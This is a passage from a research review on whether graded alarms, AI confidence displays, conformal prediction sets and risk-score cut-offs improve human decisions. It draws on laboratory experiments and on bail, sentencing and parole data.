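Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014), in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, tested the idea on 44 students who ran a simulated chemical plant. The students did subtractions to order chemicals while a detector inspected about six containers of finished product a minute. When the detector raised an alert, the students had five seconds to decide whether to click "repair", with no other information about the container.

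Of every 100 containers, 30 were faulty. All the students had detectors that were equally good at telling faulty containers from sound ones (d′ = 1.7) and always raised 68 alerts. The groups differed only in the colours of the alerts. One group saw every alert in red, another saw red alarms and yellow warnings, and the third also had an amber level between the two. Before the main run, the students practised on 100 containers and then learned what percentage of the alerts in each colour were correct. The table also shows the number of faulty containers flagged in each colour, calculated from those percentages.

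| Display | Alert | Number | Really faulty | Alerts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | Red | 68 | 43% (29) | 38 |
| Three levels | Red | 16 | 88% (14) | 16 |
| | Yellow | 52 | 29% (15) | 12 |
| Four levels | Red | 16 | 88% (14) | 16 |
| | Amber | 18 | 50% (9) | 12 |
| | Yellow | 34 | 18% (6) | 1 |

In the three-level display, the yellow warnings covered about 15 faulty containers, slightly more than the red alarms did. Students left 40 of the 52 yellow warnings unanswered. They had no way to tell one from another, so they must have let about 12 faulty containers through.

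Ignoring the warnings made sense under the experiment's scoring. Students lost two points for either a needless repair or a missed fault, so a repair was worthwhile only when a fault was more than 50% likely. Answering all 52 warnings would have led to about 37 needless repairs and lost 74 points, whereas ignoring them all would have lost 30. If anything, students answered too many. In a plant where a missed fault was more than about 2.4 times as bad as a needless repair, it would have been best to answer every yellow warning. The experiment therefore can't show that operators would neglect such warnings when missed faults are more serious.

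Students made fewer wrong decisions with three levels than with two, and fewer still with four. The improvement came from fewer needless repairs. Wiczorek and colleagues found no significant difference in missed faults, which are the more dangerous error. The response rates in the table imply about 22 needless repairs per student with two levels, 10 with three and 9 with four, and about 13, 12 and 9 missed faults. With roughly 15 students in each group, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a real fall from 13 to 9.

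The colours also made students better at telling true alerts from false ones. With only red alerts, they had no basis for choosing which to answer, so their d′ on the alerts was zero. Calculated from the group averages, d′ was about 0.9 with three levels and 1.3 with four. The students had nothing to review more closely, so this gain in sensitivity came from acting on the information in the colour.

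### Do more levels help?

Students whose alarm had four levels responded to most amber warnings and almost no yellow ones. They may have merged the four levels into two, treating amber like red and yellow like green. If so, they would have done just as well with a two-level alarm and a higher threshold.

In *Do we really need more stages?*, Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019) tested this with 60 students in the same simulated plant. They compared the three displays with a two-level alarm whose threshold lay between yellow and amber. This alarm was right 69% of the time, but it missed about 7 of the 30 faulty containers, while the other displays missed about one.

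The alarm with the higher threshold worked best. Although the detector missed more faults, its users missed fewer than any other group because they responded to the alarms they got. They all made the same number of errors of each kind, which suggests that they simply followed the alarm.

Many students merged the levels. Of the 14 with four levels, 10 ignored at least 90% of the yellow warnings, and half answered at least 90% of the amber ones. The four-level group had significantly better sensitivity than students with the ordinary low-threshold alarm. The three-level display showed no significant advantage this time.

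Other results on the number of levels are mixed too. Zirk and colleagues mention an experiment from their laboratory, with slightly different thresholds, in which four levels did beat three. Wickens and Colcombe gave student pilots alerts about nearby aircraft and found no benefit from three levels over two.

The higher threshold may have produced better results partly because it matched how participants were paid. A missed fault and a needless repair again each lost them two points, so it made sense to ignore any alert with less than a 50% chance of being right. The threshold separated alerts that were right 18% of the time from those that were right at least half the time. If a missed fault had been five times as bad as a needless repair, even the yellow warnings would have been worth answering. Zirk and colleagues also doubt that designers will deliberately build an alarm that misses more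 faults when they could be held responsible for those faults. They see four levels as a reasonable compromise.

### Warnings that operators could check

In all these experiments, an operator could only act on a warning or ignore it. Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, gave half of their 60 participants a third choice, a "check" button that opened a picture of the container with green marks on a red background. Participants could count the marks to learn whether the container was sound (15 marks) or faulty (16). The detector again raised 68 alerts per 100 containers, either all as alarms or as 16 alarms and 52 warnings.

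| | Two levels: alarms | Three levels: warnings | Three levels: alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check possible: repaired | 70% | 31% | 99% |
| Check possible: repaired without checking | 1% | 1% | 63% |
| Check possible: checked | 92% | 92% | 37% |

Without the button, participants ignored about two-thirds of the warnings. With it, they checked 92% of them.

But participants with the two-level display also checked 92% of their alarms, so the word "possibly" on a warning did not make people check more than a plain alarm did. The three-level display saved checks because people trusted its alarms enough to act on them without checking. The rates work out to about 54 checks per 100 containers with three levels and 63 with two. Similarly, seeing the AI's probability reduced the fact-checkers' effort mainly where the AI was confident.

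Participants with three levels completed more chemical orders, probably because they spent the time they saved on that task. When both groups could check the containers, those with three levels judged them no more accurately than those with two. Without the button for checking, the three-level display had led to fewer wrong decisions.

Among participants who could check, trust in the three-level display fell during the session, while trust in the two-level display rose slightly. Wiczorek and Manzey suggest that people with three levels mostly checked warnings, which were usually false, and so mostly saw the detector's errors. A reviewer who opens only the doubtful cases could underrate an AI system for the same reason.

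These checks were unusually good. Wiczorek and Manzey acknowledge that they were quick and easy and always gave the right answer. They contrast their result with an experiment by Bustamante (2008) in which the extra information still left at least 12% uncertainty and a graded alarm gave participants no benefit. A reviewer who opens a long case file and finds it inconclusive may have more in common with Bustamante's participants.

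### How much checking is worthwhile

People can also check too much. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) ran four experiments with 256 participants in all. They used an ordinary two-level alarm and varied how often it was right, from 10% of the time in one group to 90% in another. When participants could not check the alarms, the group whose alarms were right 10% of the time soon responded to only about 16% of them.

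In the second experiment, participants could check an alarm, which took about eight seconds and kept them from ordering chemicals during that time. Participants whose alarms were right 10% or 30% of the time checked almost every alarm, and checking fell significantly only in the group whose alarms were right 90% of the time. Manzey and colleagues had expected checking to peak in the 50% group, where a check resolves the most uncertainty.

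An alarm that is right 10% of the time is as predictable as one that is right 90% of the time. But participants would accept a 10% risk of a needless repair and not a 10% risk of missing a fault, even though both errors carried the same penalty. Manzey and colleagues call the resulting behavior "over-checking".

Under the pay scheme, a right decision earned two points and a wrong one lost two, so a perfect check on an alarm that was 10% likely to be right was worth 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 points. Participants in the first experiment, who couldn't check, completed about 75 orders in 13 minutes when their alarms were right half the time or less. At 1.5 points an order, eight seconds of ordering was worth about 1.15 points. By this rough estimate, a check gained more points than it lost only if the alarm was between about 30% and 70% likely to be right, and the 10% group lost points on nearly every check.

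In the third experiment, Manzey and colleagues made the check take about 14 seconds, which by the same arithmetic made it barely worthwhile even at 50%. Participants hardly changed their behaviour, and only 3 of 60 ignored more than 80% of the alarms. The fourth experiment added another task, which did affect how people responded. A busy operator may therefore stop checking sooner than one whose checks just take longer.

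In *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey (2015) made checks more burdensome for people with graded alarms. The graded alarms then had no benefit over two-level ones. Varying the proportions of warnings and alarms did not affect performance either.

Being able to check a warning seems to matter more than how many seconds the check takes. Operators checked almost all the middle-level warnings when they could look at the raw data but ignored most of them when they couldn't, which was the sensible choice under equal penalties. An organisation that sends reviewers "medium risk" cases without the evidence behind them may therefore get less careful review when it expects more, because reviewers can reasonably take the label as permission to ignore a case.

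### Pilots and an icing adviser

*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) studied instructor pilots rather than students, who have little expertise and little at stake in a simulated plant. A neural-network decision aid helped the pilots detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Two groups of 15 each flew 28 approaches in a motion simulator. One group knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other also saw continual updates on its confidence.

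Pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer icing-related stalls, in which the aircraft loses lift. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely and were more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when that response wasn't working.

The reversals suggest that these pilots used more than the confidence display. A pilot can see how the aircraft responds to a control movement without relying on the aid, and low confidence may have made these pilots readier to act on what they saw. The drop in stalls is weaker evidence of closer review. If low-confidence advice was usually wrong, pilots could have avoided some stalls by rejecting it without examining it.

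## Does showing calibrated uncertainty improve decisions?

In McGuirl and Sarter's study, pilots had fewer stalls when they could see the icing aid's confidence. In experiments with AI advice, however, people have often relied on the AI more when its confidence was high without making correct decisions more often than people who never saw the confidence score.

### Better-placed trust without better accuracy

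An early study, *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), asked 72 people online to predict whether individuals in a 1994 US census dataset earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about each individual, such as age, occupation and marital status, and how often people with each attribute earned more than that amount. They practised on 20 cases with feedback, then judged 40 more. In each of those 40, they made their own prediction, received help from a model, and chose between their answer and the model's. They earned five cents for each right answer and lost two cents for each wrong one.

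Half the participants saw the model's confidence, stated as how many times out of 10 it was right about similar people. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy checked that the model's probabilities matched the outcomes. They also drew equal numbers of cases from five levels of confidence between 50% and 100%, so participants saw more low-confidence cases than a random sample would have included.

Participants who saw the model's confidence switched to its answer more often than those who didn't when confidence was above 80%, and about as often when it was lower. Those who didn't see it relied on the model about equally at every confidence level. Seeing the confidence therefore helped participants judge when to trust the model, but the accuracy of final decisions did not differ significantly between the groups.

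Zhang, Liao and Bellamy's explanation is that the same cases were hard for both people and the model. Participants working alone were right 65% of the time and the model 75%, and the model was more accurate at every confidence level. Participants mostly agreed with the model already when its confidence was high, and their own answers were no better than the model's when its confidence was low.

The researchers had tried to give some participants an advantage by training a second model without marital status, the most informative of the eight facts, and telling these participants that they had information the model lacked. This made little difference, perhaps because the second model was only one percentage point less accurate than the first. With 36 people on each side of the main comparison, the experiment could also have missed a small gain.

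### When a confidence score can help

A little arithmetic shows why it matters whether people and the model find the same cases hard. Take all the yes-or-no cases at one level of confidence. Let a be the share that the model gets right and h the share that the reviewer would get right alone. The cases that both get right count equally towards a and h, so

a − h = (share only the model gets right) − (share only the reviewer gets right)

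When the model and the reviewer disagree, one of them must be right. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the reviewer should choose whichever answer is more likely to be correct. Without a confidence score, the reviewer has to apply one rule to all disagreements. The score improves on the best such rule only if the model is more accurate than the reviewer at some confidence levels and less accurate at others.

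In this invented example, half the cases are low-confidence. The model is right on 60% of those and on 90% of the rest, or 75% overall.

| Reviewer | Alone, low-confidence cases | Alone, high-confidence cases | Best result without the score | Best result with the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the same cases hard | 55% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Has different knowledge | 70% | 70% | 75% | 80% |

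A reviewer who finds the same cases hard as the model does, and gets 65% right overall, is much like Zhang, Liao and Bellamy's participants. This reviewer should follow the model on every case, so the confidence score doesn't change what they should do. A reviewer whose knowledge differs from the model's should follow it on high-confidence cases and use their own judgment on the rest, which raises accuracy by five percentage points.

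The reviewer must therefore have knowledge that the model lacks, and the score must help distinguish right advice from wrong advice. If the model were right on 75% of cases in both halves, a score of "75%" on every case would be accurate but would help neither reviewer.

However, real reviewers often fall short of the best policy, so showing confidence scores can help in another way. A reviewer who overrides the model too often will do better if seeing a high score stops them from doing so, even if they have no special knowledge.

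### Adding uncertainty to a prediction

This may be how participants improved in an experiment by Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023), reported in *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*. In it, 445 people each judged 40 cases about people's incomes, credit risks or students' grades. One group worked alone, another saw an AI's prediction, and a third saw the prediction with a picture of its uncertainty.

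Showing the prediction raised accuracy substantially. Adding the uncertainty raised it further, but the increase was barely significant (p = 0.049). Judging by the test statistics, the prediction improved accuracy about four times as much as the uncertainty did. Response times did not differ significantly between the groups, so the gain doesn't seem to have come from closer review.

The AI was right on 76% to 88% of the cases, depending on the dataset, and participants had only the information the AI had. Of the 148 people who saw the AI's uncertainty, 7 were more accurate than the AI that advised them, compared with 2 of the 150 who saw only its predictions. Most people would have done at least as well by copying the AI, so showing the uncertainty probably helped mainly by leading them to override the AI less.

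Marusich and colleagues stress that their uncertainty estimates were high-quality. They produced each estimate by making 100 slightly altered copies of the case and recording the range of probabilities the model gave. They then checked the results with the Brier score, the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). They acknowledge that this check needs the true answers, which real users wouldn't have.

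The check also doesn't establish that the probabilities were calibrated. Marusich and colleagues found that a Brier score of about 0.25 separated right predictions from wrong ones very accurately, but this is true almost by definition. The score for a case is below 0.25 when the model gives the true answer a probability above 50%, and above 0.25 when the model gives it less than 50%.

### A change in bias, not in discernment

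*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) gives the clearest account of what people do with confidence labels. In the experiment, 131 students chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on each of 200 missions. They had to compare travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect each vehicle, and allow for conditions such as rain. A program called the Recommender suggested a vehicle and was right 75% of the time. Students had 25 seconds to accept its advice or choose the other vehicle, and then learned the right answer.

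Sixty-seven of the students saw each recommendation labelled "somewhat confident" or "highly confident". Tatasciore and colleagues taught them that these labels meant the advice was 60% or 90% likely to be right, and it was right exactly that often.

The labels made no overall difference. Sensitivity d′ was 1.98 with labels and 1.99 without, and response bias c was −0.33 and −0.31. Average time for a correct decision was 11.07 seconds with labels and 11.29 without. But the results for each label clearly show that students used them.

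| | "Somewhat confident" | "Highly confident" |
|---|---|---|
| Advice that was right | 60% | 90% |
| Correct advice accepted (hits) | 87% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected (correct rejections) | 74% | 64% |
| Sensitivity d′ | 1.87 | 1.80 |
| Response bias c | −0.23 | −0.53 |
| Time per correct decision | 11.99 s | 10.28 s |

The lower label led students to reject more of both the wrong and the right advice. The change in their response criterion (c) was large and highly significant, but the difference in their ability to tell good advice from bad (d′) was not significant (p = 0.29). Students also spent 1.7 seconds longer on correct decisions under the lower label.

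Harder missions are unlikely to explain the extra time, because Tatasciore and colleagues assigned the labels at random among missions with correct advice and among missions with wrong advice. The mix of cases could still explain part of it, because correct decisions under the lower label more often meant rejecting the recommendation, which may take longer. Students with labels were about 0.7 seconds slower under "somewhat confident" and 1.0 second faster under "highly confident" than students without labels. These differences, which Tatasciore and colleagues did not test, suggest that the labels shifted students' effort from "highly confident" cases to "somewhat confident" ones without increasing it overall.

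A change in bias can still be useful. If a share r of the advice is right and both errors are equally bad, signal detection theory gives the value of c that produces the most correct decisions:

best c = ln[(1 − r) / r] / d′

With a d′ of 2, close to the students' average, the best c is −0.20 for advice that is right 60% of the time and −1.10 for advice that is right 90% of the time. The students' c was almost ideal under "somewhat confident" (−0.23) but far from ideal under "highly confident" (−0.53), where they still rejected too much good advice. The fact-checkers also rejected too much good advice when the AI was confident.

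Even perfect use of the labels would have improved accuracy only slightly. By the same arithmetic, an ideal decision-maker with a d′ of 2 would be right on 87.3% of missions without labels and 88.8% with them. The students' average hit and rejection rates imply that they were right on about 84.3% without labels and 84.8% with them. An experiment of this size could easily miss a gain that small, so the result is stronger evidence against a large improvement than against any improvement.

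Another display in the same experiment did improve discernment. On half the missions, students could see how the Recommender had scored each vehicle and which conditions it had used. This raised d′ from 1.81 to 2.15, and students made correct decisions about a second faster, though they also became more willing to accept advice. They could compare this information with the map and notice, for example, that the scores left out the rain.

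Tatasciore and colleagues expected the "somewhat confident" label to prompt students to check this evidence when they most needed it, but found no sign that it did. The label had the same effect whether or not the evidence was on the screen.

They also suggest why McGuirl and Sarter's pilots did benefit from confidence information. The icing aid was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and only 25% of the time when it was low. A pilot could improve by rejecting all low-confidence advice, and some reported doing that. But students who rejected everything marked "somewhat confident" would have been wrong 60% of the time.

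### What each experiment compares

Studies disagree partly because their comparison groups differ. Agarwal and colleagues found a gain of about three and a half points, but their comparison group received no AI advice, so the gain includes the value of the advice itself. The experiments in this table also differ in whether people or the AI were more accurate at each level of confidence.

| Experiment | Better on doubtful cases | Better on confident cases | Comparison group | Effect on accuracy |
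|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Liao and Bellamy | Model, slightly | Model | Same help without confidence | None detected |
| Tatasciore and colleagues | People | Recommender | Same advice without labels | None detected |
| Marusich and colleagues | Not reported | Not reported | Same prediction without uncertainty | Small gain |
| Agarwal and colleagues | People | AI | No AI advice | About +3.5 points |

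Subramanian and colleagues found a larger gain, about five points, in a fair comparison with people who saw the same suggested plants and animals without percentages. The percentages may have helped people choose among several suggested labels as well as decide whether to trust the AI.

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt, 2026) cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone as evidence that people working with AI often outperform people working alone. This comparison can't isolate the effect of a confidence display, because people working alone get neither the display nor the AI's advice.

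### The reviewer's own confidence

A reviewer's own confidence may matter more than the model's confidence score. *Why not both?* (2025) used the income task again, with 112 participants (the abstract gives 120) and a model that was right on 75% of the cases. The researchers chose cases so that people were usually sure about half of them and unsure about the rest, and so was the model. One group saw only the model's prediction, and another also saw its confidence. Two more groups saw further details, such as how often the model identified high earners correctly.

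After receiving help, all three groups that saw confidence information scored significantly above the model's 75%, while the group that saw only predictions did not. The paper concludes that uncertainty estimates are enough to improve accuracy, but this result compares the groups with the model, not with the group that saw only predictions. That group improved significantly on its own unaided answers, while two of the three groups with confidence information did not. Those two had started with higher scores, which left them less room to improve.

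People's accuracy improved most when they were unsure and the model was confident. This also happened in the group that saw only predictions, which couldn't tell when the model was confident. People in that group may have accepted the model's advice when they felt unsure, and the model was usually right when it was confident. When people were sure and the model was not, their accuracy hardly changed.

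Participants also reported relying on the model about 13% less when they were sure of their own answer, but only about 5% more when the model was confident. In a question-answering experiment, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) likewise found that the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer, while the quality of its explanation made a substantial difference.

A good rule would have reviewers weigh the AI's confidence against their own, but that works only if their own confidence is accurate. The fact-checkers in Agarwal and colleagues' study were overconfident in what they had found out themselves.

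Displays can also change how sure people feel without making them more accurate. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tested a tool for planning hospital shifts and found that people were less confident in their decisions when it showed how uncertain its forecasts were. Their confidence had no significant relation to how well they performed. A manager would therefore learn little about the display's effect on the schedules by asking users how they felt about it.

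### Numbers, needles and traffic lights

In a second experiment with 600 people and the same three datasets, Marusich and colleagues tested whether the format of the display matters. Some participants saw a single probability and others saw the spread of probabilities that the model had produced, each drawn as either a needle or a plot of dots. The researchers expected the spread to help, and the dots to show it best, but neither the information shown nor the way it was drawn had a significant effect on accuracy or response time.

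Tatasciore and colleagues cite similar results from experiments by Bartlett and McCarley (2017 and 2019), in which people judged whether an image contained more blue or orange dots. An aid displayed its certainty as a rating, as odds such as 39 to 1, or as a percentage. None of these formats improved how people used its advice.

Format can still matter on particular cases. Markus and colleagues asked 104 people to answer customers' emails by choosing among eight prepared replies. An AI ranked the replies and marked each with a decimal score or a traffic light. Overall, people with decimals chose correctly about 92% of the time and people with traffic lights about 91%, but the groups differed significantly on three of the ten emails. One of these favoured decimals (51 of 53 people chose correctly, compared with 41 of 51 with traffic lights), and Markus and colleagues could not explain why.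 The other two were the emails where the AI's first choice was wrong, and they favoured different formats:

- On one, the wrong reply scored 0.50 and the right one 0.24. With traffic lights, these were yellow and red. Of the 53 people with decimals, 51 found the right reply, compared with 43 of the 51 with lights.
- On the other, the wrong reply scored 0.57 and the right one 0.43, and both were yellow. Here 45 of the 51 people with lights were right, compared with 35 of the 53 with decimals.

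A red light apparently discouraged people from choosing the right reply. Two yellow lights seem to have left the decision to them, while a slightly higher decimal seems to have led them towards the wrong reply. This interpretation is based on two emails, and Markus and colleagues did not vary which emails the AI got wrong, so the difficulty of the emails may partly explain the results. They also had no group without uncertainty information, so the experiment can't show whether either format improved decisions.

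Expressing uncertainty in words has similar limits. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier research in which hedged answers made people less confident and less willing to accept the AI's advice, but did not make them more accurate. In signal-detection terms, this could reflect a change in bias without a gain in sensitivity.

Another possibility is that people misread even an accurate number. Prospect theory, a theory of choice under risk by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, holds that people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. Its standard formula for the weight that people give to a stated probability p is

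w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

where γ sets the strength of the distortion. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, use γ = 0.71, an earlier estimate for Americans. With that value, people treat a stated 90% like 79% and a stated 10% like 17%. Nizri and colleagues therefore altered calibrated probabilities in the opposite direction before displaying them, so that people would act as if they had understood the true figure.

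They tested this with rain forecasts and loan applications. In the rain experiment, 150 people saw forecasts produced by one of five methods, with 30 people per method, and said how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor event. Calibrating the model alone did not bring people's decisions closer to its predictions. Calibrating it and then applying the correction gave a significantly higher correlation between decisions and predictions than any of the other four methods. Reported trust did not differ.

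A higher correlation means that people followed the model more closely, which improves decisions only where they should follow it. The correction also deliberately makes the displayed number wrong, so anyone who compares it with a decision threshold or checks it against past outcomes will be misled.

### Lists of possible answers

When a case has many possible answers, the software can show a prediction set, which is the model's list of plausible answers. A shorter list indicates greater confidence. Conformal prediction is a method for building these lists so that they contain the correct answer in a chosen share of cases.

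Suppose designers want to show reviewers a list of possible names for the object in each photograph, and want the list to include the right name for 90% of photographs. They have 99 photographs whose contents they know. For each one, they subtract the probability the model assigned to the right name from 1. They sort the 99 results from smallest to largest and take the 90th, which might be 0.85. For a new photograph, the list then includes every name with a probability above 15%. If the model assigns 94% to "cup", the list has one name. If it assigns 40% to "cup", 30% to "bowl" and 20% to "vase", the list has all three.

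The method works because, if the new photograph comes from the same source as the other 99, its result is equally likely to fall anywhere in the sorted order, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90 of the 100. This holds even if the model's probabilities are poorly calibrated. But the 90% is an average over all photographs, so lists with many names may contain the correct one less often.

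*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested the lists on 450 people. Participants named objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, identified the emotion in online comments, or classified names in sentences from Wikipedia. They got no help, a list that always had three answers, or a conformal list that contained the correct answer about as often as the three-answer list did. The conformal lists averaged between 1.7 and 2.5 answers.

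People with conformal lists were significantly more accurate than people with three-answer lists on all three tasks. On the emotion task, they got 59.1% right, compared with 55.4% for people with three-answer lists. They were also faster on the Wikipedia task, but the differences in time on the other two tasks were not significant.

Conformal lists helped most when they contained a single answer, just as the fact-checkers gained mainly on cases where the AI was confident. People without help also did worst on the cases with long lists, so people and the model again found the same cases hard. On the tasks involving emotions and Wikipedia names, people with lists still did worse than the model's top answer. They could not copy that answer from a list with several answers, because Cresswell and colleagues did not mark it.

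The three-answer list is also a weak comparison, because it adds two wrong answers even when the model is certain of the right one. Cresswell and colleagues did not test a single best answer. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) did, in a large online experiment reported in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*. Each participant labelled 16 images. On easy images, participants were no more accurate with conformal lists than with a single answer or a fixed-length list, and sometimes less accurate. Conformal lists had some advantage on images that the researchers had corrupted to differ from the model's training data, especially when the lists were short.

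Long lists give people little information. *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams* found that lists helped people overall, but that conformal lists could be too long to be useful. Cresswell and colleagues criticise that experiment because its researchers picked the images by hand, which breaks the guarantee that the lists contain the correct answer at the chosen rate.

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out the more basic difficulty that there is no single best way for a person to use a prediction set. Unlike a list of plausible answers, a calibrated probability can be used directly to weigh the consequences of each choice. Under the rule in the photograph example, the list for the mole with a 12% probability of melanoma would contain only "harmless", because answers below 15% are left out. The dermatologist would see an apparently certain answer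 even though the probability of melanoma is above the 10% threshold for a biopsy.

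## How do people treat cases on either side of a displayed threshold?

If the mole's probability of melanoma had been 16% instead of 12%, its list would have included melanoma, even though the evidence would have been almost the same. Any display that sorts scores into labels will treat some nearly identical cases differently.

### Two cases near the line

Suppose software recommends acting on every case with a calibrated probability of 0.50 or more, and colours those cases red and the rest amber. Cases scoring 0.49 and 0.51 get different colours and different default actions, but if acting wrongly and wrongly failing to act are equally bad, the decision hardly matters in either case. Choosing the less likely answer for 100 such cases would cause only about two extra mistakes.

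A reviewer who knows only the score loses little by following the colour, but one with other evidence should combine it with the score by multiplying the odds by the evidence's likelihood ratio (how many times more probable the evidence is if the answer is yes than if it is no). The odds are 0.96 to 1 for the first case and 1.04 to 1 for the second, so the same evidence should lead to different decisions only if its likelihood ratio is between 0.96 and 1.04, where it barely favours either answer.

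Colour bands widen the range of evidence that leads to different decisions on two cases just either side of a threshold. If amber covers 0.25 to 0.50, red covers 0.50 to 0.75, and cases are spread evenly, a reviewer who sees only the colour can do no better than treat every amber case as 0.375 and every red case as 0.625, or odds of 0.6 and 1.67. Any evidence with a likelihood ratio between 0.6 and 1.67 then leads to different decisions on the two cases. This happens even when the reviewer reads the colours correctly, because the colours don't show that both cases are next to the boundary.

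If a display marked each case's score on a scale from 0 to 1, with a line at the 0.50 threshold, the markers for two cases just either side of the line would almost touch. Reviewers might still respond mainly to which side each marker is on.

### Bail decisions in Kentucky

The best evidence on real decisions comes from courts. In Kentucky, an official gave each arrested person points for the answers to yes-or-no questions, mostly about criminal history, to predict whether they would miss court or be rearrested. Totals of 0–5 counted as low risk, 6–13 as moderate and 14–24 as high. The official then phoned a judge, who heard the risk level but not the points and set bail within a few minutes.

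In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money, but made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk". Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, reconstructed the points for about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013 and compared defendants on either side of the cut-offs.

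After the law, defendants just below the cut-off between moderate and high risk were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above it. Only 16% of defendants with 14 points avoided it, so this is a large difference for one point on the checklist.

The recommendation can't explain the whole jump, because the label also changes between scores of 13 and 14, and the share of defendants with a previous felony conviction rises from about 40% to about 60%. Both differences already existed before the law, when the jump was 6.5 points. Subtracting that from the 12.7-point jump after the law leaves 6.2 points for the recommendation.

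The subtraction would be exact if officials had always told judges the risk level before the law took effect, but they didn't have to. Albright used the cut-off between low and moderate risk to estimate how often they did. The recommendation is the same on both sides of that cut-off, so any jump in judges' decisions there should come from the risk label.

| Cut-off | Period | What changes at the cut-off | Jump in release without money bail |
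|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate/high (13/14) | Before the law | Label, felony convictions | 6.5 points |
| Moderate/high (13/14) | After the law | Label, felony convictions, recommendation | 12.7 points |
| Low/moderate (5/6) | Before the law | Label, if the judge heard it | 7.9 points |
| Low/moderate (5/6) | After the law | Label | 9.9 points |

Dividing 7.9 by 9.9 suggests that judges used the risk level in about 80% of cases before the law. With this correction, the recommendation accounts for 4.6 to 6.2 of the 12.7 points, and the label and felony convictions together account for the rest. The pre-law figures are much less precise because they cover less than three months.

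The 9.9-point difference is the clearest sign that a label can change a decision by itself. Judges were also about equally lenient across the moderate band, whether a defendant had 6 points or 13, one short of "high". But among low-risk defendants, leniency fell steadily as points rose. Albright suggests that judges could easily recognise people with almost no criminal record, but couldn't tell from a phone call whether someone with several risk factors was near the top or the bottom of the moderate band.

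### Did the judges look less closely?

The jump shows that judges decided differently on either side of a cut-off, but not how carefully they considered either group. The court records contain the decisions, but not what the judge asked or how long the call lasted. A jump would appear if judges asked the same questions about everyone but leaned towards release on hearing "moderate", or if they stopped asking questions when they heard that word.

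One result suggests that the recommendation did more than change judges' beliefs about risk. Albright looked at people accused of misdemeanours who had no points. Their low risk was obvious without a label, and judges already released 66% of them without money bail before the law. After it, that share rose by about 15 percentage points relative to high-risk defendants. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation makes mistakes less damaging for judges, because a judge who follows it can share the blame if the released person commits a crime. In signal-detection terms, this would be a shift in response bias. The study didn't test whether judges became better at telling good recommendations from bad ones.

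Judges also often went against the recommendations. The figures imply that, even at 13 points, roughly 70% of defendants still got money bail after the law recommended against it. American Constitution Society (2018), a policy brief on Kentucky and Virginia, reports that risk-score reforms had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges differed enormously in how closely they followed the recommendations. A cut-off can therefore produce a clear jump among borderline defendants even when most decisions go against the recommendation.

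### Sentencing and parole

Virginia gave a risk score to people convicted of certain nonviolent felonies. If the score was below a cut-off, a box on the cover sheet labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" was ticked. Judges could look up the exact score on a later page. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that people just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than people just above it, and received sentences about 23% shorter.

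So making the exact number available didn't remove the jump, though nobody recorded how many judges turned to the later page. The tick also changed when judges had to justify a sentence in writing. Virginia requires this for any sentence outside its guidelines, and the tick brought lighter punishments within them. Judges could therefore give a lighter sentence without a written justification to someone who scored just below the cut-off, but not to someone just above it. Prosecutors also had the scores during plea negotiations, so some of the jump may have arisen before a judge saw the case.

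A separate score for sex offenders instead raised the maximum recommended sentence at each of three cut-offs. People just above a cut-off received sentences 34% longer than people just below it. For nonviolent offenders, Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that using the scores reduced reoffending, and judges seemed to use them less over time. In the published version of the paper (2024), they also report no detectable gain in public safety.

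Albright cites two related studies. Cowgill (2018) also found that criminal proceedings changed abruptly where a risk label changed. Hausman (2024) found that US immigration officials released half as many people after their software stopped recommending release. The software's predictions changed at the same time, so the change in recommendations may not be the only cause.

Assamidanov and Powell (2023) found in *Striking a Balance* that parole officers in Georgia overrode their software's recommendation in 2,195 of 8,352 cases at its cut-offs, or 26%. The software scored people from 1 to 10 and recommended standard supervision for scores up to 5, high supervision for 6 to 8 and specialised supervision for 9 and 10. When officers overrode it, they chose stricter supervision somewhat more often than lighter supervision.

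The comparison doesn't show that officers reviewed borderline cases more closely, because it leaves out cases in the middle of a band, where they may have overridden just as often. Assamidanov and Powell estimate that overrides to stricter supervision reduced reoffending, while overrides to lighter supervision had no significant effect. This doesn't establish that officers chose the right people, because stricter supervision might have reduced reoffending for anyone near the cut-off.

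### Extra lines on laboratory results

Researchers have tested different ways of drawing a threshold on medical test results, where patients often see a number outside the "standard range" and can't tell whether it is dangerous. Courts changed labels and recommendations without testing this.

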